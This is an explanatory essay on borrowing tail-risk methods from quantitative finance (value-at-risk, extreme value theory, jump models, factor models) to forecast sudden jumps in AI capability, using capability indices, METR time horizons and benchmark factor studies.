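# Tail-risk methods from quantitative finance for forecasting jumps in AI capability

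## What the finance tools estimate and what a jump in AI capability is

Quantitative finance has statistical methods for estimating how large a rare loss could be. Banks, funds and their regulators use them to estimate, for example, the loss that a portfolio has a one in a hundred chance of exceeding over the next ten days. AI safety teams have a similar problem. They can extend the trend in model capabilities by a year, but they also need to estimate how far above that trend next year's models might be, because they have to build tests and safeguards before those models exist.

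### Returns, volatility and the normal distribution

Financial analysts usually work with returns rather than prices. A return is the change in the natural logarithm of a price over a fixed period, such as a day. Returns defined this way can be added across successive periods to give the return over the whole span. A share that halves and then doubles has returns of −0.69 and +0.69, which sum to zero because the price is back where it began. For small changes, the return is nearly the same as the percentage change.

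Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, roughly the typical distance between a return and the average. If daily returns are independent of each other, volatility grows with the square root of time, so a share with a daily volatility of 1 per cent has a ten-day volatility of about 3.2 per cent. Correlation describes how closely two series move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (exactly together). A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls, so only one outcome in a hundred lies above the 99 per cent quantile.

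Calculating a quantile from volatility requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The usual starting point is the normal distribution (the bell curve), which depends only on a mean and a standard deviation. About 95 per cent of outcomes lie within two standard deviations of the mean, and 1 per cent lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below it. If its returns were normally distributed, the share described above would lose more than about 7 per cent in only one ten-day period out of a hundred.

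The assumption is least accurate far from the centre of the distribution. Under a normal distribution, a daily fall of five standard deviations should happen about once in 14,000 years of trading. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent, about twenty times its ordinary daily volatility. A distribution's tails are the regions of extreme outcomes at either end, and a tail is fat when extreme values are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

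### Where the tools come from

Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952 made correlation central to investment. A portfolio split equally between two shares, each with a volatility of 20 per cent, has a volatility of 20 per cent if the shares are perfectly correlated but only 14 per cent if they are uncorrelated. A thousand shares have almost half a million pairwise correlations, so in 1963 William Sharpe proposed a shortcut that led to factor models. A factor is an unobserved source of variation that moves many series at once. A series' specific variation is the part that the shared factors don't explain.

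In 1963, Benoit Mandelbrot showed that large changes in cotton prices were far too frequent for a normal distribution. Extreme value theory, which statisticians had been developing since the 1920s, models such changes by fitting a curve to the extremes alone. Its key quantity is the tail index, the exponent that determines how fast the probability of extremes falls with size. A lower index means a fatter tail, where the probability falls more slowly. In 1976, Robert Merton added sudden jumps to the standard model of share prices. In Merton's model, the price moves continuously between jumps that occur at random times, so an analyst must also estimate how often the jumps occur and how big they are.

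Value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold that an outcome will exceed with a stated small probability over a stated period; the 7 per cent loss above is an example. J.P. Morgan did much to popularise VaR by publishing its RiskMetrics risk model in 1994. According to RiskMetrics Group's *Return to RiskMetrics*, the model's two basic assumptions are that returns are normally distributed and that a weighted average of past returns, with recent ones counting most, gives the best estimate of volatility. By the group's own account, the model became the standard in the field. VaR does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average of those outcomes. Philippe Artzner and colleagues laid the groundwork for it in the late 1990s.

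### Capability as a series of numbers

A traded share has a price at every moment of the trading day, but researchers have to construct a data series for AI capability from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of capability, because weak models all score near the bottom and strong ones all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by statistically combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a capability index that gives each model one number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version in different units, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

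The frontier is the highest capability score of any model released up to a given date. It rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) on the scale of Ho and colleagues. One year's rise is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

A second measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates it mostly on software tasks. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so its logarithm has risen roughly linearly, as the index has. Ho and colleagues found that the index accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and by their conversion a gain of 0.55 index units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. The index therefore already behaves like the logarithm of a price, and the plain change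 in the index corresponds to the return.

Unlike prices, the capability frontier cannot fall, because it is the best result so far. It stays flat between record-setting releases and then steps up. Its changes are therefore all zeros and positive steps, which don't fit a normal distribution. A normal distribution can at best describe the errors of a forecast over a fairly long period, such as a year.

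### Jumps, trend breaks and threshold effects

A jump is a one-off rise in the level of capability well above what the trend and ordinary noise would produce. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, measures such rises in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a metric had been gaining 2 a year until it reached 600 five years ago, and it is now at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large, and it reserves "robust" for cases that its researchers judge to depart clearly from the earlier trend.

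Those categories are far too coarse for AI. Ten years at 0.55 units a year is 5.5 units, more than four times the whole distance from Claude 2 to GPT-5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. A model one year ahead of trend would not appear in the tally at all, yet by the same conversion it could handle tasks more than seven times as long as expected. (Neither group makes this comparison; it is simple arithmetic on their figures.)

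The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern, a steamship from the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier warships rather well.

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump in level. The Great Eastern was a jump in ship size with no obvious trend break, since about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. High-temperature superconductors show both a jump and a break. YBa2Cu3O7 put the record temperature 140 years ahead of the previous trend in 1987, and the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The combination may be common. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted fifteen trends with a sharp change of rate, fourteen of which had a discontinuity at the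 same time, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

A jump and a change in the rate of progress can look identical right after a surprising release, but they affect forecasts differently. A jump of half a unit leaves every later forecast half a unit too low. If the rate instead doubles from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year, the forecast is too low by 0.55 units after one year and 1.65 after three. Ho and colleagues see signs of a break in 2024.

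In a threshold effect, smooth progress on one measure suddenly makes a task possible. Aeroplanes gained range and speed gradually from 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles nonstop. Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that people could have foreseen a similar leap, by the intercontinental missile in 1957, by tracking the range and speed of rockets. A threshold effect is therefore easier to foresee than a true jump, provided someone is tracking the right underlying quantity.

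The same thing can happen with reliability. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step job, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time succeeds at about 5 per cent of such jobs. Its success rate rises to 37 per cent if it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and to 90 per cent at 99.9 per cent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that threshold effects exist, and gives the example of prompting a model to reason in steps, which helps only above a certain scale. It predicts that the overall impact will be small, because other technologies have thresholds too and large jumps in them are rare.

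That document also assumes that general capabilities will not jump relative to inputs, meaning computation, data and research effort. It does not assume the same relative to calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, capability could rise sharply within months and still be on trend for the amount of research done. A safety team has to respond in calendar time, so it needs to prepare for jumps relative to calendar time. Data on inputs may still help explain such a jump or give some warning of it.

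A bank's loss is itself the harm the bank fears, but a gain in AI capability causes harm only through access, intent and the failure of safeguards. A forecast of the gain does not predict any of these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the first existence of a capability, usually inside the company that developed it, from its deployment and from measurable effects on society.

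### Why the upper tail matters

A bank worries about the lower tail of its returns, while a safety team worries about the upper tail of capability gains. Reversing the sign lets both use the same formulas. A bank protects itself by holding capital against losses over a bad two weeks, whereas a safety team relies on a margin between what current models can do and what would be dangerous, and on having enough time to react.

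Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and estimates that the dangerous level is 0.4 units above the present frontier. The trend predicts a gain of about 0.28 units between tests. Whether the margin is safe depends on the probability of a gain above 0.4, which the central forecast does not include. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a margin a "safety buffer" and warns that tests of current systems cannot predict discontinuous progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that margins must widen as gains become less predictable, until adequate protection costs too much. It also argues that developers can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general.

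Researchers disagree about how fat this tail is. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where the base rate is very low. In the group's historical data, large robust discontinuities occurred about once per thousand years in any one trend. Even that rate is roughly an upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain discontinuities. But the rate covers only jumps worth a century or more of progress, so it is little help in estimating the chance that a model arrives one year early.

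Forecasters' record on AI is less reassuring. Sarma and colleagues report that in a forecasting contest begun in 2021 by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, the result on a mathematics benchmark fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems on which the best score rose from 2 to 25 per cent within months of its release in November 2024. Scores on single benchmarks move more abruptly than broad averages, so these two cases are better evidence that forecasters were overconfident than that general capability jumped.

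### Partial precedents and suspected weak points

No established literature seems to apply the whole toolkit to AI capability, but some work on AI risk uses parts of it. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, links crossing a critical threshold to a fat-tailed loss distribution from extreme value theory. The argument is purely theoretical and treats harm as an automatic result of the crossing, which is the step that most needs evidence. *Dark Speculation* (2025) models frontier AI risk with jump processes, each with its own arrival rate and size distribution, much as in Merton's model.

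*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to harmful answers. If a single query has probability *F* of staying below some level of risk, the worst of *n* independent queries exceeds that level with probability 1 − *F*ⁿ. When *F* is 0.999 and *n* is 1,000, this probability is 63 per cent. The frontier of AI capability is also a maximum, taken over released models, so a year with more releases has more chances of a high record, although models that share methods and data are hardly independent.

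Sarma and colleagues come closest to explicitly proposing that these finance methods be used to forecast AI capability. They write that monitoring for short timelines should be "closer to quantitative finance than traditional technology forecasting". They mean using many models that take in frequent signals of different kinds and are corrected by human analysts. The forecasting methods they review are surveys, prediction markets, trend extrapolation and models based on computing power.

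These methods may be hard to transfer to AI. The process that generates AI progress may be changing (what statisticians call nonstationarity), which would make past data a poor guide to the future. Developers choose what to build, what to release and which benchmarks to aim at, and they can respond to the forecasts. The frontier also moves only a handful of times a year, so forecasters have far fewer observations than a bank with thousands of daily returns.

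## Measuring the size of a capability gain

A return of 10 per cent makes a shareholder's stake about 10 per cent larger, whatever the starting price. Quoting the price in cents instead of dollars adds a constant to its logarithm and leaves every return unchanged. Risk formulas depend on this consistency. An analyst who pools returns from 1990 and 2020 to estimate volatility assumes that a return of a given size was the same kind of event in both years. A forecaster who pools gains in AI capability from 2023 and 2026 needs an equally stable unit, and it is doubtful that one exists.

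### How the index gives each model a number

The capability index of Ho and colleagues comes from one equation, which predicts the score of any model on any benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. With a slope of 1, a model must be two units above the difficulty to score 88 per cent, but with a slope of 4, half a unit is enough.

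Researchers observe only the scores, so they estimate C for each model and D and α for each benchmark by minimising the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on large values. Scores exist for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, which gives roughly five scores per estimated parameter.

The equation does not fix the zero point or the unit of the capability scale. Predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is halved and every α is doubled. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A gain of one unit in capability therefore raises a model's log-odds on WinoGrande (the logarithm of its ratio of right to wrong answers) by one. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one of the original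 units about 24 ECI points.

### One gain on several scales

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Ho and colleagues put them at 1.77 and 2.65, a gain of 0.88 units. To convert this into a time horizon, they fitted the formula

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

which gives about 7 minutes for GPT-4o and 3 hours for GPT-5. The constant 4.58 cancels in a comparison of two models, so the ratio is exp(3.69 × 0.88), or about 26.

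A capability gain could also be measured by the increase in training computation needed to produce it. Ho and colleagues find that, within a family of models built by the same methods, capability rises by about 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training computation rises by one. At that rate, a gain of 0.88 units would require about 190 times as much computation. The rate is an average over three families, which individually give figures from 80 to 1,500 times, so this measure is too uncertain to use for individual releases.

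| Scale | GPT-4o | GPT-5 (high) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of Ho and colleagues | 1.77 | 2.65 | 0.88 units |
| ECI | 128.4 | 149.6 | 21.3 points |
| Time horizon implied by the index | 7 minutes | 3 hours | 26-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 6% | 91% | 85 percentage points |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 (much harder mathematics) | 0% | 27% | 27 percentage points |

The benchmark scores come from Epoch AI, and the FrontierMath figure for GPT-4o is from later versions of the model. The original GPT-4 scored 92 per cent in 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a successor could gain at most 8 percentage points. The conversion from ECI points to time horizons is also unsettled. When Epoch launched the ECI, its rule of thumb was that 5 points doubled the horizon, which makes the gain 19-fold instead of 26-fold.

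When the progress happened also depends on the scale. OpenAI's o3, released between the two, stands at 2.51. The step from o3 to GPT-5 is 16 per cent of the whole gain in index units, but 42 per cent of it in minutes. An analyst could therefore flag that step as a jump when measuring in minutes but not when measuring in index units.

### Where the equal intervals come from

Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. One argument against taking this literally is that scores alone only rank models. If one model scores 73 per cent on a test and another scores 50, the first is probably better at whatever the test covers, but measuring how much better requires a curve that relates scores to capability.

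The choice of curve determines which gains in capability count as equal. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 50 to 73 to 88 to 95 per cent. With the logistic curve, these are three equal gains. With the cumulative normal curve, another common choice, the last gain is only 80 per cent as large as the first. The last gain is 56 per cent as large as the first with an asymmetric curve called the complementary log-log, and 121 per cent as large with that curve's mirror image.

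Fitting many benchmarks together does not remove the problem. A researcher could replace C with any strictly increasing function of C, bend each benchmark's curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The published scale comes from requiring all 38 curves to have the same logistic shape, apart from being shifted and stretched. There is no strong reason to expect tests as different as multiple-choice quizzes and long programming tasks to share a shape, and with so few scores it would be hard to check whether they do.

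Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so different tests determine the lower and upper parts of the scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If newer tests concentrate on skills that new models happen to have gained, the index will rise faster even if progress across all skills is steady.

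Despite these objections, no reasonable choice of curve would make GPT-5 look like a small step from Claude 2. But Ho and colleagues also see signs of an acceleration in 2024, and that result is sensitive to the choice of curve. In their fit, the frontier rises by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. If each unit above the April 2024 frontier counted as 0.51 of a unit below it, the acceleration would disappear and every model would keep its rank.

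Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a speed-up in three of four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly tried to improve. The fourth measure shows no speed-up, but it has only about a year of data from before the supposed change. It is based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress may really have sped up in some skills and not in others, in which case a single number would summarize it poorly. Factor models are one way to estimate how many numbers would be enough.

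### Predicting measurements outside the index

The best evidence for the index is its success in predicting time horizons, where combining benchmarks works better than using one alone. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion on about 60 per cent of the models in METR's data, and it explained 85 per cent of the variation in the rest. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, explained 75 per cent when used alone, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent.

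This is a much weaker test of the intervals. Squaring every model's index would make a small gain near GPT-5 count for 1.9 times as much as the same gain near Claude 2. For models spread evenly between those two, the original index would still explain 99 per cent of the variation in the squared one. With 15 per cent of the variation in time horizons unexplained, a forecaster could not confidently tell the two scales apart. Time horizons, like the index, also come from a logistic curve, so the two measures may agree partly because they share an assumption.

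Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This is good evidence that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But a rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot support any claim about the size of the gaps between them.

### Human working time as a unit

The time horizon seems a better unit because an hour of skilled work has a meaning outside AI research. METR pays software engineers to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, although it relies on an expert's estimate for 29 per cent of its 228 tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time.

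*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It replaces the line with a flexible curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. Fitted to the results of 26 models, the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and produce the same logarithmic "return".

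To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families and predicted how models would do on them. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was within the margin of error.

The formula above places GPT-4o in the flat region. The 26-fold gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 combines a 4.3-fold rise from 7 to 30 minutes with a sixfold rise from 30 minutes to 3 hours. If the flat region is real, the second rise represents most of the gain in ability.

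Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimate ability directly, without converting it into human time, their estimates match METR's published series almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's series is therefore a good measure of ability on its own tasks, even if the minutes on its axis are sometimes misleading. Nobody knows whether the straight line continues beyond the longest tasks in the set, which take a person about 30 hours. Forecasting a month-long horizon requires assuming that the line continues or takes some other shape.

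The required success rate also affects the size of a gain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate *p* as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply success falls with task length. The 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of h when β is 1 and a sixteenth when β is 0.5. Because one curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks, better results on hard tasks can lower a model's estimated 80 per cent horizon (METR, 2026), so a model could drop in the ranking despite improving.

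A tenfold gain on METR's tasks does not necessarily mean that a company could hand over jobs ten times as long. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real work often depends on other tasks and other people, and that its goals can shift along the way. Epoch AI asks in *Where is my ten minute AGI?* why systems with hour-long horizons had not automated more of the work that takes people less than an hour, such as writing emails. Part of the answer may be that human time is a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

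### Which statistics survive a change of scale

Some statistics don't need equal intervals. If a forecaster replaces the index C with g(C), where g is any strictly increasing function, the ranking of models stays the same, including which model is at the frontier. If the forecaster also converts a given level with g, the date on which the frontier crosses it stays the same, and so does the lag between the dates on which two developers reached it.

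Quantiles of a forecast also carry over from one scale to the other. If there is a 95 per cent chance that next year's frontier will be below 3.2 on the index, there is a 95 per cent chance that the horizon implied by the formula will be below 23 hours. A safety team that wants the probability of crossing a danger level can therefore work on whichever scale is convenient. The probability of using up the safety margin in the earlier example is the same on either scale, even though the margin's size of "0.4 units" has no fixed meaning.

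Averages and variances depend on the scale, such as hours or log hours, and so does expected shortfall, because it is an average. For example, two forecasts might both give a 5 per cent chance of a horizon above 16 hours. In the first, the cases above that threshold are split evenly between 20 and 180 hours. In the second, they are all 70 hours. Measured in hours, the first forecast has the worse expected shortfall, at 100 against 70. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 60 hours for the first and 70 for the second, so the second is worse. The tail index can also change with the scale.

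Acceleration depends on the scale, for the reason already given. The number of years by which a model is ahead of trend also depends on the scale, because calculating it requires extending the old trend to a level it had not yet reached, as with the Great Eastern.

Forecasters can safely convert even a quantile to a new scale only if they have already finished the forecast. Fitting a new trend on the new scale can give a different result, because a straight line with normal errors in index units becomes a curve with non-normal errors in hours. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fits four growth curves to the time-horizon data. The curves fit past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

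### Measurement error

AI capability is measured much less precisely than a share's closing price, which is known to the cent. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 0.70 index units by the formula of Ho and colleagues, or more than a year of frontier progress at their average rate. The interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in a discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, was nearly as wide in proportion, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes.

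The intervals widened because the models had begun to solve the hardest tasks. Without tasks that a model reliably fails, little limits the estimate from above, so the uncertainty is greatest on the high side, which matters most to a safety team. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The choice of analysis also affects the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and probably explains the drop from 14.5 hours to 12.

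A forecaster who wants something like a financial return needs the error in the change between two models. The models' separate intervals aren't enough to calculate it, because the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. The errors probably move together, since both models attempt many of the same tasks, but METR resamples the data independently for each model, so the published intervals give no covariance. If the intervals are treated as symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about one standard error when the errors are uncorrelated, and 2.3 standard errors when their correlation is 0.8, which is only an illustrative figure. The evidence for a real improvement could therefore be weak or fairly strong, depending on the correlation, which METR does not publish.

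Noise that is unrelated to true progress also makes progress look more volatile than it is, because its variance adds to that of the true gains. The frontier is defined by the highest estimate, so it tends to select models whose estimates are too high. For two equally capable models with independent errors as large as those for Opus 4.6, the higher estimate would exceed the true value by about 45 per cent on average.

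### Irregular releases and revised data

AI developers release models at irregular intervals, and METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Two consecutive data points can therefore be a week or several months apart, and a gain over a week cannot be compared directly with a gain over several months.

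The gain per release depends on release policy as well as on progress. A developer that gains 0.2 units in six months can release one model at the end or two models along the way, each 0.1 units better than the last. The frontier ends at the same level, but the largest gain per release is half as big in the second case. A tail model fitted to gains per release would therefore give different risk estimates for the two histories. Gains over fixed calendar periods are safer to use, although developers can still affect them by delaying a release past the end of a period.

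Epoch tested whether release frequency could explain the acceleration it found. It repeated the analysis with record-setting models only, with the main numbered releases of three developers, and with two daily series. For the days between records, it used the latest record in one series and a straight line from one record to the next in the other. The broad conclusions held in all four cases.

The straight-line version suits that purpose but not estimating risk. It uses the next record to fill in the days before anyone knew about it, and it hides the jumps a forecaster is looking for by replacing each one with many small daily gains. It also creates hundreds of data points that add no information.

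Past values also change. Epoch refits all its data together, so a new benchmark result can slightly alter the scores of old models. When METR moved to a larger task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), most new estimates fell within the old intervals, but the growth trend looked somewhat different. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) reports that all the values in Anthropic's own version of the ECI shifted slightly after the company based a new model's estimate on 11 evaluations instead of 25. To test a forecasting method fairly, a researcher needs the figures as they stood on the forecast date, because revised figures contain information that forecasters did not have. Even with a complete archive, a record that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 contains only seven full six-month periods by December 2026.

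## Factor models: shared and separate movements in benchmark scores

A capability index gives a safety team one forecast of overall capability, but most dangerous capabilities belong to a particular field, such as hacking or biology. The team also needs to know how much of a leap in one field would come from a general rise in capability and how much would be confined to that field. Factor models are the standard tool investors use to split share-price movements in this way.

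### The model and the covariance it implies

A factor model describes the returns of N shares over one period as

r = Bf + e

Here r is the list of returns, f is a much shorter list of factor movements, and e is the list of specific movements. B is a table of loadings, which are how much each share typically moves when a factor moves by one unit. If the market factor rises by 5 per cent, a share with a loading of 1.2 should rise by 6 per cent. If it actually rises by 10 per cent, the other 4 percentage points are its specific movement.

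The model assumes that specific movements are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other. The covariance matrix of the returns (the table of every share's variance and every pair's covariance) is then

BFB′ + D

F is the covariance matrix of the factors, and B′ is B with its rows and columns swapped. D has the specific variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all co-movement between shares comes from BFB′. Suppose two shares have loadings of 1.2 and 0.8 on a market with a volatility of 15 per cent, and each has a specific volatility of 20 per cent. Their covariance is 1.2 × 0.8 × 15² = 216. Their variances are 1.2² × 15² + 20² = 724 and 0.8² × 15² + 20² = 544, so their correlation is 0.34.

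A full covariance matrix for 500 shares has 125,250 distinct entries. Sharpe's single-factor model replaces them with 500 loadings and 500 specific variances, if the analyst sets the factor's variance to 1.

Sharpe used a market index as the factor. When no such series is available, analysts often extract factors from the returns themselves using principal components. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the series that captures as much of their variance as possible, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance. A component's variance is its eigenvalue. If the analyst first rescales every series to a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of series, so with 12 series, a component with an eigenvalue of 6 accounts for half the total variance. Principal components include some specific variation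 along with the shared variation. Factor analysis is designed to avoid this by estimating B and D together.

### Noise in estimated correlations

Estimated correlations are never exactly zero, even between unrelated series, and principal components pick out the largest accidental patterns. Random-matrix theory predicts how large these will be. For N uncorrelated series with T observations each, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the largest estimated one will be close to

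(1 + √(N/T))²

For 500 shares and 1,000 days of returns, this bound is about 2.9. A component with an eigenvalue below 2.9 may therefore be noise, even if it appears to contain almost three times the variance of a single share. When Laurent Laloux and colleagues applied this kind of test to 406 large American shares in 1999, noise could account for about 94 per cent of the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue, which represented the market as a whole, was far above the bound.

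The smallest eigenvalues are misleading too. In the same example, the lowest would be about (1 − √0.5)² = 0.09, so the corresponding portfolio would appear to have only 29 per cent of its true volatility. An investor looking for the safest portfolio would tend to choose that one.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated covariance matrix S with a weighted average, δM + (1 − δ)S, where M is a simpler matrix, such as the one implied by a one-factor model. If M sets all correlations between the shares to zero and δ is one half, the extreme eigenvalues of 2.9 and 0.09 move to about 1.96 and 0.54. A larger δ removes more noise but also more real structure. In the early 2000s Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf showed how to estimate the best δ from the data.

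### How many factors benchmark scores contain

When factor models are applied to AI, benchmarks take the place of shares and AI models take the place of days. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every test with the same setup. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and analysed the 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

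The first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance. To find out how many components were more than noise, Zhu compared their eigenvalues with those from random data sets of the same dimensions. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, while 95 per cent of the random data sets had a first eigenvalue below 1.79 (the formula above gives 1.83). The second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below its threshold of 1.57. By this test the benchmarks share a single factor, and the work-related ones have no factor of their own.

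Zhu also found that three factors predicted scores slightly better than one. Zhu hid each work-related benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain excludes zero. Three factors also did better on seven of the eight remaining benchmarks. The plain average did better when Zhu used prediction methods built from decision trees, but these methods had larger errors with both the average and three factors.

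The two tests are compatible, because a factor can be real and still too weak to pass the eigenvalue test. This matters for tail forecasts because a factor that has not moved scores much so far could still cause a large jump later. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It also used data from Artificial Analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

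In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six factor structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A version that also let the benchmark factors correlate with each other fitted the observed correlations slightly better but was much worse at predicting held-out answers. It scored 0.77, against 0.95 for the simpler version, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The extra parameters had probably fitted noise.

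In the same study, the general factor rose reliably with model size, while several of the benchmark factors hardly changed. Some of these depended more on training than on size. Instruction tuning strongly raised the factor specific to an instruction-following test and seemed to lower the one specific to MuSR, a reasoning test. A developer can therefore change one skill without changing the rest.

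Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the models by the general factor after adjusting for who had submitted them and how they had been tuned. About 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1 per cent. A ranking that is dependable overall can therefore be unreliable at the very top, which defines the frontier. However, the leaderboard includes thousands of variants of a few base models, so the problem may be less severe among the leading companies' flagship models.

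Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after the general component, which captured only about half the variance in Epoch's data. A second component, which was borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The evidence is weak because many scores were missing and Epoch filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which can itself create patterns. But Ho and colleagues saw something similar in their prediction errors, where Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

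Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on many different tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world, a company that put most of its effort into hacking or biology could produce a large leap there with little sign of it in other fields. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world.

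### Levels rise together even when surprises do not

The main flaw in applying factor models to benchmarks is that the AI studies fit them to scores, which are levels, while financial analysts fit them to returns, which are changes. Two share prices that both rise over twenty years have highly correlated levels, even if their daily returns are unrelated. Benchmark scores have also risen with time and computing power, so they can be highly correlated even if gains on one benchmark are unrelated to gains on another.

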